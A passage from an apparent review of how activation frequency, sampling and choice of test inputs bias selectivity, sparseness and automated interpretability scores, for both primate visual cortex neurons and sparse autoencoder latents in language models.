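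Passage length also matters. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) counts a passage as active if at least one token activates the latent, and uses accuracy as the detection score. If a latent is active on a random 1 percent of tokens, about 28 percent of 32-token passages and 72 percent of 128-token passages contain an activation. At 10 percent of tokens, 97 percent of 32-token passages do. Detection is then a weak test of what the latent responds to, because almost any passage activates it. Fuzzing can still test which tokens activate it.

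### Descriptions that are too broad

The label-corruption tests described earlier also show how frequency affects these scores. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 metrics, and only five reliably fell both when labels were deleted and when false labels were added. These were correlation, cosine similarity, F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate), intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all thresholds.

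Correlation passes only if it is computed on a representative sample of inputs. It fails on a sample of 25 inputs from the top 0.2 percent of activations and 25 random ones, which is similar to the usual sample for simulation. The next table gives the average drop in each score when random false labels double the size of the concept, for simulated ideal units that are active on exactly the inputs that carry their concept. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 1.

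| Activation frequency | Correlation, all inputs | Correlation, strongest and random inputs | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| 0.1% | 0.15 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |

A detection test with equal numbers of active and randomly chosen inactive passages measures balanced accuracy. A description that is twice as broad as it should be halves the score of a unit that is active half the time. The same error barely lowers the score if the unit is active on only 0.1 percent of inputs, because the description wrongly covers just another 0.1 percent and a random sample will rarely include one of those inputs. Tests with random inactive passages therefore favour rarely active units.

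In a second experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used units with a known function, mostly the output neurons of classifiers. They scored every pairing of a unit with a description and checked whether the correct pairs scored highest. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random scoring gets about 0, correlation scored 0.88 when computed over all inputs and 0.66 when computed over the most strongly activating inputs and random ones. Hidden units may behave differently, but the simulations suggest that the problem would be worse for rare latents.

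Cosine similarity did nearly as well as correlation, at 0.87, but it has the baseline problem described earlier. When the researchers added 1 to every activation in one network, the result for cosine similarity fell from 0.90 to 0.04. The result for correlation didn't change, because correlation subtracts each unit's mean first.

Researchers can still include extra active passages in a test if they correct for them afterwards. They can calculate the precision at natural frequency from the hit rate, the false-positive rate and the activation frequency, as in the example above. The estimate will be rough, because a few more or fewer false positives change it considerably. If the description had fitted two of the 100 inactive passages instead of five, the estimated precision would have been 4.3 percent instead of 1.8 percent, and if it had fitted eight, 1.1 percent.

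Another solution is to use inactive passages that are harder to tell apart from active ones. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, tested descriptions of about 100 randomly chosen latents in each of eight language models. Their score is the probability that the scorer rates an active passage as more likely than an inactive one to activate the latent, so guessing gives 0.5. The average across models fell from 0.79 with random inactive passages to 0.68 with inactive passages that activate a similar latent. Swapping the explainer and scorer gave averages of 0.76 and 0.68. The harder passages thus removed between 30 and 40 percent of the descriptions' advantage over guessing.

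Random inactive passages also make it hard to detect when a latent responds to only part of the concept in its description. If a latent responds to only half of all harmful requests, "harmful requests" is too broad a description, but the test will show this only if its inactive passages include some of the requests the latent missed. For a concept that occurs in 0.1 percent of passages, ten random passages have about a 1 percent chance of including an example.

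Tian and colleagues found such latents with the newly written texts described earlier. Of the 1,347 latents with automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 23 activated on at most a fifth of these texts. The quality of the generated texts does not explain these failures. Human raters judged 79 percent of the texts that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 percent of the texts that did activate it.

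### Using only the strongest activations

The score also depends on which active passages are tested. Paulo and colleagues take ten from each tenth of a latent's activation range. With this sampling, they found that descriptions written from the strongest examples alone are concise and good at excluding inactive passages, but miss many weaker activations. A test limited to the strongest activations would not have revealed this. However, showing the explainer examples from the whole range sometimes produces descriptions too broad to be informative.

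Some current scores leave out the prediction step. In *ScopeSAE*, GPT-4o reads the passages that activate a latent most strongly, then describes and rates the latent in the same response. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) asks a judge for a "monosemanticity score" from 1 to 5, where 5 means a clear pattern with no exceptions among the examples. Neither prompt includes inactive passages, so the judge has no direct evidence that a description such as "formal English" is too broad.

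Scores based on the strongest examples usually favour frequently active units, for the same reason that precision did for image classifiers. This advantage can reverse if rare latents have fewer examples. If 90 percent of a latent's activations fit its main pattern, five random examples will all fit 59 percent of the time, but twenty will all fit only 12 percent. A rule that requires every example to fit for the top mark therefore favours latents with fewer examples.

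### The score in SAEBench

The automated interpretability score in *SAEBench* is a form of detection that uses the 14 passages described earlier, four chosen for their activations and ten at random. The score is the proportion of passages that the judge, GPT-4o-mini, classifies correctly. A rare latent is almost always inactive on the ten random passages, so a judge that always answered "inactive" would score 0.71. The appropriate baseline for these latents is therefore 0.71, not 0.5.

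The ten random passages also make the test harder for frequently active latents. Suppose two latents have descriptions that each fit 90 percent of passages with strong activations, 50 percent of passages with weak ones and 5 percent of inactive passages. One latent is active on one token in 10,000, and the other on 4 percent of tokens, scattered at random. Each passage is 21 tokens long. The rare latent's test will almost never include a weak activation, and its expected score is 0.94. For the frequent latent, between five and six of the ten random passages will be active on average, mostly weakly, and its expected score is 0.75.

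This may explain part of what the benchmark found. SAEs with a lower L0 get better automated interpretability scores, and frequently active latents tend to be less interpretable. The SAEs have 16,384 latents and an L0 from about 20 to 640, so an average latent is active on 0.12 to 3.9 percent of tokens, which covers much of the range in the example. Frequently active latents may really be harder to interpret, but the test would give them lower scores even if they weren't. *SAEBench* records each latent's activation frequency, so researchers could check by comparing latents with similar frequencies.

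The same problem affects comparisons between SAEs of different widths. At a fixed L0, the latents in an SAE with 16 times as many latents are active a sixteenth as often on average. Automated interpretability scores rise with width in *SAEBench*, whereas Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity falls. These results are compatible because ten random passages are unlikely to include one where a rare latent fails to respond to its concept.

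### How repeatable the scores are

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much a latent's score changes when researchers repeat the procedure with one element altered. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. The table gives the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. Values below 0.5 count as poor. The first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

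| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sample of activating passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| The model that writes the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| The wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Simulation and detection are robust to rewording but not to a new sample of passages. In simulation, the latents that score highest with one sample are no more likely than the others to score highest with another. Fuzzing is unreliable in every row, which is surprising given how well it agreed with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' study. A low intraclass correlation can come from a noisy test or from latents that differ little in quality. Either way, a single run is a poor basis for choosing the most interpretable latents.

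Scores differed less between types of SAE than between samples of passages. For simulation on Pythia, the sample of passages accounted for 59 percent of the variation in scores and the type of SAE for less than 7 percent. A small advantage for a new SAE after one run may therefore be due to chance in which passages were sampled.

Using more examples reduces noise but excludes rare latents. Van der Ben and colleagues sampled 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens from each collection of text, so a latent had to be active on at least one token in 32,000 to have about ten activations. Requiring ten activating examples removed 51 percent of the latents for Apertus. Paulo and colleagues had a similar problem with a much larger sample, because about 30 percent of the latents in one wide SAE were active no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens.

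Repeatable scores could still be wrong, and they are difficult to check against a known truth. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trains SAEs on artificial data built from 16,384 known directions, then checks whether benchmark scores track how well each SAE recovered those directions. It names three measures that can be validated this way, none of which uses written descriptions. The known directions are random vectors with no text attached, so a language model would have nothing to describe.

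### Several descriptions for one unit

A polysemantic unit needs more than one description. If a neuron responds equally often to legal text and to recipes, an accurate description of its response to one will miss half of its activity. Two recent methods generate several descriptions per unit and use them to estimate how polysemantic it is.

In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) rank excerpts of up to 512 tokens by a unit's average activation and sample about 1,000 from the top 1 percent. An algorithm sorts these into five clusters of similar texts, and a language model describes each cluster from the 20 excerpts in it with the highest activation. The polysemanticity score is the average similarity between embeddings of the five descriptions, so a low value indicates a polysemantic unit. An earlier method had labelled one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly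 monosemantic, but PRISM's descriptions of it ranged from quantities to indefinite articles.

PRISM covers a larger share of a rare unit's activity than of a frequent one's. If a unit is active in 0.5 percent of excerpts, the top 1 percent includes all of them. If it is active in half of excerpts, the top 1 percent includes only the strongest 2 percent of its active excerpts, and the unit can look monosemantic because its other meanings activate it less strongly. Averaging over a whole excerpt also favours meanings that recur throughout it. A single activation of 10 gives an average of 0.02 over 512 tokens, while fifty activations of 1 give 0.10.

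To test the descriptions, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write ten texts for each one and compared the unit's activations on these with its activations on 1,000 control texts. The score is the probability that a matching text activates the unit more than a control text does. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, PRISM's descriptions averaged 0.65, about the same as the single descriptions from Bills and colleagues' method (0.64). The best of PRISM's five descriptions for each neuron averaged 0.85. Choosing the best of five raises the score even when all five are useless, to an average of about 0.61 with ten matching texts and 1,000 controls. Both the 0.85 for GPT-2 XL and the 0.71 for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B are well above that.

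PRISM did worse on SAE latents. For the SAEs of Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google, its descriptions averaged 0.43. The best of five averaged 0.54, still below the 0.58 for another method's single description. Part of the reason may be that the printed formula counts ties as zero. Under that formula, a latent that responded to 40 percent of the matching texts and none of the controls would score 0.40, while the usual formula, which counts a tie as half, would give 0.70. If the researchers' code follows the printed formula, the score penalises latents for being inactive on most texts.

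*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of descriptions vary. One language model writes a broad account of the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, another splits this account into separate conditions, and an algorithm groups similar conditions. A third model then revises each group's description over about five rounds, using the correlation between predicted and actual activations as feedback. Revision raised this correlation by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested, for example from 0.60 to 0.66 in an early layer of Gemma 2 2B. Some improvement is expected, because the model revises the descriptions to maximise the same score that the paper reports.

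NeuronScope found about five meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, but two to three in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. These counts come from the first model's description of the texts that activate each neuron most strongly, and the revisions don't change them. Liu and colleagues instruct that model to keep every plausible pattern, which could inflate the count, but the texts it is given leave out any meaning that produces only weak activations. A difference in counts between two neurons could therefore reflect how often each is active, since the same number of top texts covers a smaller share of a frequently active neuron's activity.

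## Averages over many units

Researchers often describe a whole brain area or sparse autoencoder (SAE) with one number, such as the average of its units' scores or its population sparseness, which comes from applying the lifetime sparseness formulas to many units' responses to one input. Either number can change because some units are more active than others, or because the sample leaves out inactive units.

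### Neurons that always fire more

In an example from Lehky and colleagues, 99 neurons fire at 10 spikes per second whatever the stimulus, and one always fires at 100. Population sparseness is high, but for reasons that have nothing to do with coding. The mean rate is 10.9 and the mean of the squared rates is 199, so the activity fraction is 0.60 and its rescaled version, S, is 0.41. The excess kurtosis is 95. Because no neuron's rate changes with the stimulus, each has a lifetime S of 0, and the population's activity carries no information about what the animal is seeing.

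Lifetime sparseness can also be high when population sparseness is low. If 100 neurons all respond equally to the same one of 100 images and to nothing else, each has a lifetime S of 1, but the population S for that image is 0. The two measures are sure to agree on average only if all the neurons share one response distribution and respond independently. A code with high lifetime sparseness doesn't necessarily use few spikes, because doubling every response leaves S unchanged.

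Dividing each neuron's responses by that neuron's own mean removes the artefact in the first example. All 100 neurons then have a response of 1 to every stimulus, and S falls to 0. The division leaves lifetime sparseness unchanged but alters population sparseness, because each neuron has a different divisor. Lehky and colleagues applied it to their 674 monkey neurons, with these median results:

| Measure | Single neurons | Population, raw rates | Population, divided by each neuron's mean |
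|---|---|---|---|
| Excess kurtosis | 1.88 | 9.61 | 7.98 |
| Entropy score | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Rescaled activity fraction | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Zipser index | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

Population sparseness exceeds single-neuron selectivity on every measure, even after the division. The share of the gap that comes from unequal mean rates depends on the measure. The division removes about three-quarters of the gap in the rescaled activity fraction but only a fifth of the gap in kurtosis. The kurtosis figure is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives mean values of 12.51 before the division and 5.31 after it, a much larger drop.

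An earlier study found no difference between the two kinds of sparseness. Lehky and colleagues think its sample of 44 neurons and 20 images was too small to reveal one, because the difference shrinks in small samples.

They also tried dividing each neuron's responses by their standard deviation, and population sparseness fell sharply, to below the single-neuron level. Removing the most selective 10 percent of neurons hardly changed population sparseness, while removing the 10 percent with the widest range of responses lowered it sharply. Mixing neurons with narrow and wide response ranges is enough to produce heavy tails. Suppose all neurons have normally distributed responses with the same mean, but the standard deviation is 1 for 90 percent of them and 5 for the rest. Each neuron's kurtosis is then 0, but the kurtosis across the population is about 13.

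The neurons with wide ranges respond differently to different images, so they carry information, and their effect is not an artefact in the same sense as that of the neuron that always fires at 100. Lehky and colleagues suggest that the brain may use this diversity to make its population code sparser than single neurons could. However, the extreme responses always come from the same tenth of the neurons. Dividing by the standard deviation can show whether sparseness depends on such a group. Berkes, White and Fiser (2009), in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, did this before comparing population sparseness between animals, so differences in range between neurons can't account for their results.

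If the visual system were organised to maximise sparseness, later areas should score higher than earlier ones. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* cites recordings that show no increase from V1, the primary visual cortex, to V4, an intermediate area, and describes visual cortex as distributed rather than strongly sparse. Lehky and colleagues, however, found much higher kurtosis in inferotemporal cortex, beyond V4, than an earlier study had found in V1, even after adjusting for that study's smaller number of stimuli. The evidence therefore doesn't support a steady rise, but sparseness could still increase after V4.

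### The same neurons for every stimulus

Sparse coding is supposed to mean that different stimuli activate different small groups of neurons. Population sparseness doesn't test this, because it is calculated for one stimulus at a time. Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021), in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, add a measure that does, the pseudosparseness index. To calculate it, they correlate the whole population's responses to every pair of stimuli and average the correlations. The index is 0 if each stimulus activates an unrelated set of neurons and 1 if the pattern is always the same, as with the 99 neurons at 10 and the one at 100. Two of their simulated populations had the same kurtosis, 1.705, but indices of 0 and 1.

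The index is roughly the share of the variation across neurons that stays the same from one stimulus to the next. It ranged from 0.59 to 0.98 across 12 sets of recordings from seven areas of the macaque cortex. In one monkey's V1, it was 0.78 for both striped patterns and natural images, which leaves only about a fifth of the variation to distinguish the stimuli. The same neurons also tended to respond strongly to both kinds of image: the average responses of the 66 neurons to the patterns correlated at 0.987 with their average responses to the natural images.

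A simulation suggests that differences in resting activity are a major cause. Each model neuron had a bell-shaped tuning curve, a random gain that multiplied its response and a random baseline, representing resting activity, that added to it. Removing the differences in baseline between neurons lowered the index from 0.74 to 0.33. Changing the average baseline or the spread of gains had little effect. The index also rose when the stimuli covered only part of the range the neurons were tuned to, because some neurons then had nothing to respond to. This may have inflated some of the highest values, which came from tests with only eight shapes.

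Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno warn against computing the index after dividing each neuron's responses by their mean or subtracting the mean, since either step pushes the index artificially towards zero. Both steps give every neuron the same average response, so each neuron's deviations from that average sum to zero over the stimuli. If the responses to each stimulus are about equally spread out, the average correlation for m stimuli must be about −1/(m − 1), or −0.14 for eight stimuli, whatever the neurons encode. The normalisation that removes one artefact from population sparseness therefore makes the index meaningless as a check on it.

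### Neurons missing from the sample

Averages also depend on which neurons the experimenters found. A conventional electrode detects a neuron by its spikes, so it tends to miss neurons that seldom fire. Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador (2008), in *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, used glass pipettes that attach to a cell whether or not it is active. In 145 neurons from awake rats, the median spontaneous rate was 2.8 spikes per second, and some neurons fired less than once in 100 seconds. Half of all the spikes came from 23 neurons, or 16 percent.

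Half of the neurons tested didn't change their firing in response to any sound. At any moment, fewer than 5 percent had raised their rate by more than 20 spikes per second. If a conventional electrode had missed half of the unresponsive neurons, two-thirds of the neurons would have appeared responsive instead of half.

Imaging can detect inactive neurons that electrodes miss. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* reports that a given natural image drove about 0.5 percent of neurons in awake macaques to at least half of their maximum response. Estimates from electrode recordings had been considerably higher. The missed neurons may not be the only reason for the difference, because imaging measures the fluorescence of a calcium indicator, not spikes.

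Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these causes in *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons*. They compared 41,578 imaged neurons with 11,030 neurons recorded with electrodes, all from the visual cortex of awake mice that saw the same images, films and moving gratings in nearly identical equipment. The neurons' preferred stimuli were consistent across the two methods, but electrode recordings showed a larger share of responsive neurons, while imaging showed higher selectivity, measured mainly with S.

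They first ruled out several explanations. Matching the samples by cortical layer or by how much the mice ran made almost no difference. Electrode recordings from mice with the calcium indicator were much like those from ordinary mice, so the indicator wasn't changing the neurons' behaviour enough to matter.

Most of the difference in selectivity came from the calcium signal. Several spikes in quick succession produce a disproportionately large signal, while a single spike is often undetectable above the noise. A neuron that fires four spikes for one orientation and one spike for each of seven others has an S of 0.39. If the signal grew with the square of the number of spikes, S would be 0.86, and if single spikes were never detected, it would be 1. This is similar to the iceberg effect, except that it comes from the measuring instrument.

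Siegle and colleagues passed the electrodes' spikes through a model of the calcium indicator and analysed the result as if it came from imaging. For moving gratings, the average Jensen-Shannon distance between the two distributions of S fell from 0.41 to 0.14. Sampling error alone would have given about 0.06. Selectivity scores also depend heavily on the method of extracting events from the fluorescence. One imaged neuron had an orientation score of 0.91 with a method that discards small events and 0.45 with one that keeps them.

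The calcium model didn't explain why the electrodes found more responsive neurons. It made 8 percent of neurons switch between responsive and unresponsive, but about equally many switched each way. Two properties of electrode recordings are more likely causes. The recordings miss neurons, since the number found per probe implies a density of about 42,000 per cubic millimetre, less than half the known density. The software also assigns some of one neuron's spikes to its neighbour, an error called contamination, which makes an unresponsive neuron look responsive.

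When Siegle and colleagues limited the electrode data to neurons with no detectable contamination, both responsiveness and selectivity moved closer to the imaging results. Dropping the least active 61 to 93 percent of imaged neurons, depending on the visual area, gave the closest match in responsiveness. But it made the mismatch in selectivity worse, because the most active imaged neurons were also the most selective. By contrast, in Lehky and colleagues' electrode recordings, neurons that fired more tended to be less selective, so excluding less active neurons can either raise or lower average selectivity. After all of Siegle and colleagues' corrections, selectivity was still higher with imaging.

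These differences can change what a study concludes about a brain area. Siegle and colleagues grouped neurons by which of four types of stimulus they responded to reliably. In the imaging data, only about 10 percent responded to all four, and the largest group responded to none. In the electrode data, about 40 percent responded to all four, and every neuron responded reliably to at least one. Raising the threshold for a reliable response in the electrode data from 25 to 40 percent of trials made the two sets of results very similar.

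### Which latents count in an average

Researchers can list every latent in an SAE, so they can't miss one the way they can miss a silent neuron, but they still have to decide which ones to score. They most often leave out dead latents, which never become active over some long stretch of training or test data. Leaving these out is often unavoidable, but it can make an SAE with many dead latents look good. Suppose two SAEs have 10,000 latents each. In the first, 5,000 are dead and 80 percent of the rest are interpretable. In the second, none are dead and 75 percent are interpretable. The first has the better average, although it has 4,000 interpretable latents and the second has 7,500. Reporting the number of dead latents, and the amount of text searched for them, next to the average would prevent this mistake.

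Even among latents that are active, an ordinary average gives equal weight to one that is active on half of all tokens and one that is active on one token in a million. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argue that this can be misleading. Someone who looks at the latents active on a typical piece of text will see the frequent ones again and again, so an uninterpretable latent does more harm the more often it is active. They recommend also reporting an average weighted by activation frequency:

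weighted score = Σ fᵢsᵢ / Σ fᵢ

where fᵢ is latent i's activation frequency and sᵢ is its interpretability score.

The argument uses an imaginary SAE in which most latents each detect one particular pair of words, while a few uninterpretable latents do all the reconstruction. For example, if 9,900 latents are each active on one token in 10,000 and have a perfect score of 1, and 100 latents are each active on half of all tokens and score 0, the ordinary average is 0.99. But the average weighted by how often each latent is active is 0.02, because about 50 uninterpretable latents and one interpretable latent are active on each token.

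To estimate the weighted average, researchers should draw latents in proportion to their activation frequency and take an ordinary average of their scores. If they instead drew 100 latents from this SAE with equal probability, they would miss all of the frequent ones more than a third of the time, and each of those samples would have a weighted average of 1. In earlier work, Smith and colleagues drew latents with equal probability and excluded those below a minimum frequency. Such a cutoff removes latents with too little data, but it doesn't give the most frequent latents any extra influence.

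Which average is appropriate depends on the purpose. The unweighted average describes a latent picked at random from a catalogue, while the weighted average describes an activation picked at random from ordinary text. If the test makes rare latents look better than they are, as detection with random inactive passages tends to, weighting reduces those latents' influence on the average but doesn't correct their individual scores.

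### What L0 leaves out

L0, like population sparseness, does not show how evenly activity is spread across units. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents and exactly 100 are active on each token, giving an L0 of 100. All the latents might be active equally often, or 50 might be active on every token, with the other 50 activations spread evenly over the rest. If latents are simply on or off, population kurtosis is 159 in both cases. The pseudosparseness index would be about 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, where half of the active latents are the same on every token.

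Smith and colleagues point out that a training penalty on L0 allows this because it depends only on the latents' average activation frequency, not on how frequency varies between latents. To discourage latents that are active on more than about 10 percent of tokens, they added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency. In SAEs with about 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, this eliminated most of these latents but made reconstruction slightly worse.

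Smith and colleagues' conclusions about interpretability depended on which average they used. Ordinary averages showed no clear pattern across SAE types. Weighted averages fell as L0 rose for nearly all types, but for SAEs with the new penalty they began to rise again at high L0, which Smith and colleagues can't explain. They also note that the penalty may only split a frequent, uninterpretable latent into several rarer ones that are just as uninterpretable. If the scores stayed the same, this split wouldn't change the weighted average. But if the scoring method favours rare latents, splitting would raise the weighted average without making the latents more interpretable.

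Comparisons between SAEs with different L0 have a further problem, because L0 affects what the latents represent as well as how often they are active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, studied this with artificial data built from known directions, which they call features. In the simplest case, five features were each active 40 percent of the time, so two were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then trained another SAE with an L0 of 1.8, starting from the correct solution. When one feature tended to occur with each of the others, the latents for those others each absorbed some of its direction. When that feature instead tended to be absent when the others were present, the latents absorbed a negative amount of it.

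The SAE mixes features because it can no longer use a separate latent for every active feature. If two features often occur together, including some of the second in the latent for the first improves reconstruction on average, even though the latent no longer represents a single feature. In a larger test with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, the trained SAE with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct features and the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Researchers commonly compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction quality against L0, which here would have led them to reject the correct SAE.

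Setting L0 too low made every latent mix concepts. Too high an L0 also caused mixing, but many latents remained correct. This conflicts with automated interpretation results, where SAEs with a lower L0 usually score better. A rarely active latent may be easy to describe from its strongest examples and still include parts of other concepts.

Nobody knows the correct features for real language models, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used two indirect measures. One is how strongly ordinary inputs align with the directions of latents that should be unrelated to them. This alignment increases when latents mix features. The other is how well a few latents can classify labelled text. For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, both measures pointed to an L0 of around 200, while many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100. Frequency affects the classification test, because a few latents can classify more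 texts correctly if they are active more often. But that effect alone would make performance keep rising with L0, and in their tests it peaked and then declined.

### Sparse circuits of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, conclude that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents. They measure sparsity by how many units a model needs for a particular task, not by how many are active on a token or how often each one is active.

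Their main task is subject-verb agreement. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the start of a sentence, such as "The parents", and has to prefer "are" to "is". Arora and colleagues estimate how much each unit contributes to this preference and keep only the units with the largest contributions, which they call a circuit. They fix all the others at their average activation over a set of sentences. If m is the strength of the preference for the correct verb, then

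faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

where "with nothing" means that every unit is fixed at its average. A good circuit has a faithfulness near 1. To check that nothing important is missing, they also do the reverse, fixing the circuit and leaving everything else free. The same ratio, which they then call completeness, should be near 0. The sparser basis is the one that reaches these values with fewer units. A unit counts once for each token position where the circuit uses it.

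About 200 neurons came close to both targets, roughly as few as with SAE latents. Arora and colleagues attribute the better results for SAEs in earlier comparisons to two choices. Those studies used the combined output of each layer of neurons instead of the neurons' own activations, which required circuits about 100 times as large, and they estimated contributions with a noisier method. The new comparison gave SAEs an advantage, because a circuit could include an extra unit containing everything the SAE failed to reconstruct.

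Resting activity has little effect on this count. A neuron with a high but constant output would count as active on every token, but fixing it at its average doesn't affect the result, so the circuit doesn't need it. The main version of the method also estimates contributions from the difference between two sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, so constant activity cancels out.

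Activation frequency can still matter, but in the opposite direction to most selectivity scores. Suppose one neuron responds to all plural subjects, while an SAE has ten latents that each respond to a tenth of them. A circuit for the whole set of sentences then needs either one neuron or ten latents. The neuron gets the better count because it is active more often, even if each latent has a narrower and clearer meaning. The neuron might also respond to something unrelated, such as the names of chemicals, and it would still count as one unit because the test sentences contain none. A small circuit is therefore good evidence that researchers can trace this behaviour through a few neurons, but it doesn't establish that those neurons are monosemantic.

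## The choice of test inputs

Every selectivity score depends on both the unit and the test inputs, so changing the inputs can change the score even if the unit stays the same.

Activation frequency is the simplest case. If a test set mixes several kinds of input, then

f = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

where wᵢ is the share of inputs of kind i and fᵢ is how often the unit is active on that kind. The values of fᵢ depend on the unit, but the researcher chooses the values of wᵢ, and every score that depends on f inherits that choice.

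### Combinations of features and tolerance for position

Neurons in inferotemporal cortex respond to a broad range of images, although popular accounts of the visual system hold that neurons become more selective for particular objects at each later stage. *Balanced Increases in Selectivity and Tolerance Produce Constant Sparseness* (Rust and DiCarlo, 2012) examined this apparent contradiction by comparing inferotemporal cortex with V4, an earlier area, in macaques. Inferotemporal neurons were more sensitive to particular combinations of features and also more tolerant, meaning they kept responding when those features moved or changed size. Sparseness for natural images was closely matched in the two areas. In both, an average neuron fired at more than half of its highest observed rate for about 10 percent of the images.

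The two changes can offset each other. Suppose a certain curve and a certain pattern of stripes each appear at any given position in 10 percent of photographs, independently of each other. A unit that responds to the curve at one position is active on 10 percent of photographs. A unit that responds only when both features appear at one position is active on just 1 percent. But if the second unit responds to the pair at any of ten positions, it is active on about 9.6 percent. The two units then have nearly the same sparseness, although they detect very different things.

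The tie depends on which photographs are used. If every picture showed these features at one fixed position, the first unit would be active on 10 percent of pictures and the second on 1 percent, and their excess kurtosis would be 5.1 and 95. If the experimenters instead moved one picture containing the pair of features across 20 positions, the first unit might respond at one position and the second at ten. Their excess kurtosis would then be 15 and −2, so the second unit would look less selective even though it needs a combination of features.

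The 10 percent figure also depends on the best image shown, because that image sets the highest observed rate. Still, other recordings imply a similar figure. A neuron with the typical response distribution that Lehky and colleagues fitted would exceed half its highest response on about 7 percent of their 806 images.

Within each area, sparseness rose with sensitivity to combinations and fell with tolerance, as in the example. We therefore can't tell from a neuron's sparseness which of the two properties produced it. Sharpee and colleagues (2013) recorded each V4 neuron's responses to an average of about 30,000 frames from natural films. They found that neurons selective for tighter curves were less tolerant of shifts in position, and suggest that this helps explain why sparseness varies so widely within V4. If tight curves are also rarer in natural scenes, the two properties' effects on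 sparseness would reinforce each other in single V4 neurons instead of cancelling out.

*Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions* (2016) found that sparser inferotemporal neurons were more tolerant, meaning that they ranked eight shapes in a more similar order at different sizes, positions or orientations, even if their overall firing changed. This "relative tolerance" correlated with sparseness at 0.55 for size, 0.39 for position and 0.33 for orientation. Noise could produce part of these correlations. If a neuron's preferences are identical at two sizes, but noise adds a variance of 1 to responses whose true variance across shapes is 4, the measured correlation between its responses at the two sizes will be about 0.8. If the true variance is only 0.25, the correlation will be about 0.2, so a weakly tuned neuron will seem less tolerant.

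### Why single-neuron scores are more exposed

Lehky and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could design a perfectly unbiased set of images, because nobody knows which features make up a monkey's visual world. They therefore ran the oversampling test described earlier, in which counting 100 effective images twice lowered the average neuron's kurtosis by 29 percent and counting 100 ineffective ones twice raised it slightly.

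They ran a similar test on population sparseness. To avoid repeating images, they created 100 simulated ones by shuffling each neuron's responses among the 100 added images. Average population kurtosis changed little, from 12.51 to 12.09 with effective images added and to 12.73 with ineffective ones.

However, the added images were atypical. They made up only 100 of the 906 images, so these small shifts imply an average kurtosis of about 8.7 for the effective images and 14.5 for the ineffective ones. Population kurtosis is calculated separately for each image, so adding images changes the average but not the existing values. A single neuron's kurtosis is calculated across all the images at once, so adding images changes the mean and spread used to judge how extreme each response is. The choice of inputs therefore needs more care when scoring individual units, and most scores in interpretability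 research are of this kind.

### Code and conversation

Text varies at least as much as photographs do. Suppose a latent is active on every semicolon and nothing else, and that semicolons make up 3 percent of tokens in code but 0.01 percent in conversation. SAEBench uses passages of 21 tokens. The last column of the table gives the share of passages of that length in which the latent would be active at least once if semicolons were scattered at random.

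| Test text | Activation frequency | Excess kurtosis | Passages with an activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 3% | 28 | 47% |
| One-tenth code, the rest conversation | 0.31% | 319 | 6% |
| Conversation | 0.01% | 9,995 | 0.2% |

The latent detects semicolons perfectly in every row. A researcher who tested it on code would call it fairly common, while one who used a small sample of conversation might find it dead. Changing the test inputs can also reverse how two latents rank. A latent for written laughter, active on 0.001 percent of tokens in code and 0.2 percent in conversation, would have a far higher kurtosis than the semicolon latent on code and a far lower one on conversation.

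The test inputs also determine the base rates, which affect precision, and the average similarity, which sets the chance level of the MonoSemanticity score. Matching units on activation frequency doesn't help if the frequencies were measured on different collections of text.

Researchers can make their results easier to compare by reporting them separately for each kind of text. Readers can then use the formula above to calculate the activation frequency for another mixture of these texts. They can also calculate the kurtosis if the researchers report the averages of the activation and of its second, third and fourth powers, because the same formula applies to each average.

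The choice of text can also hide a second meaning. Suppose a latent responds to the word "class", which is a programming keyword in code and means a lesson in conversation. The word makes up 0.2 percent of tokens in code and 0.02 percent in conversation. On either kind of text alone, the latent appears to have one meaning. In a collection that is 1 percent code, the keyword accounts for about 9 percent of activations, and a random sample of ten activations would contain no keyword uses about 38 percent of the time. In a collection that is half code, the keyword accounts for about 91 percent of activations.

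### The same word with different meanings

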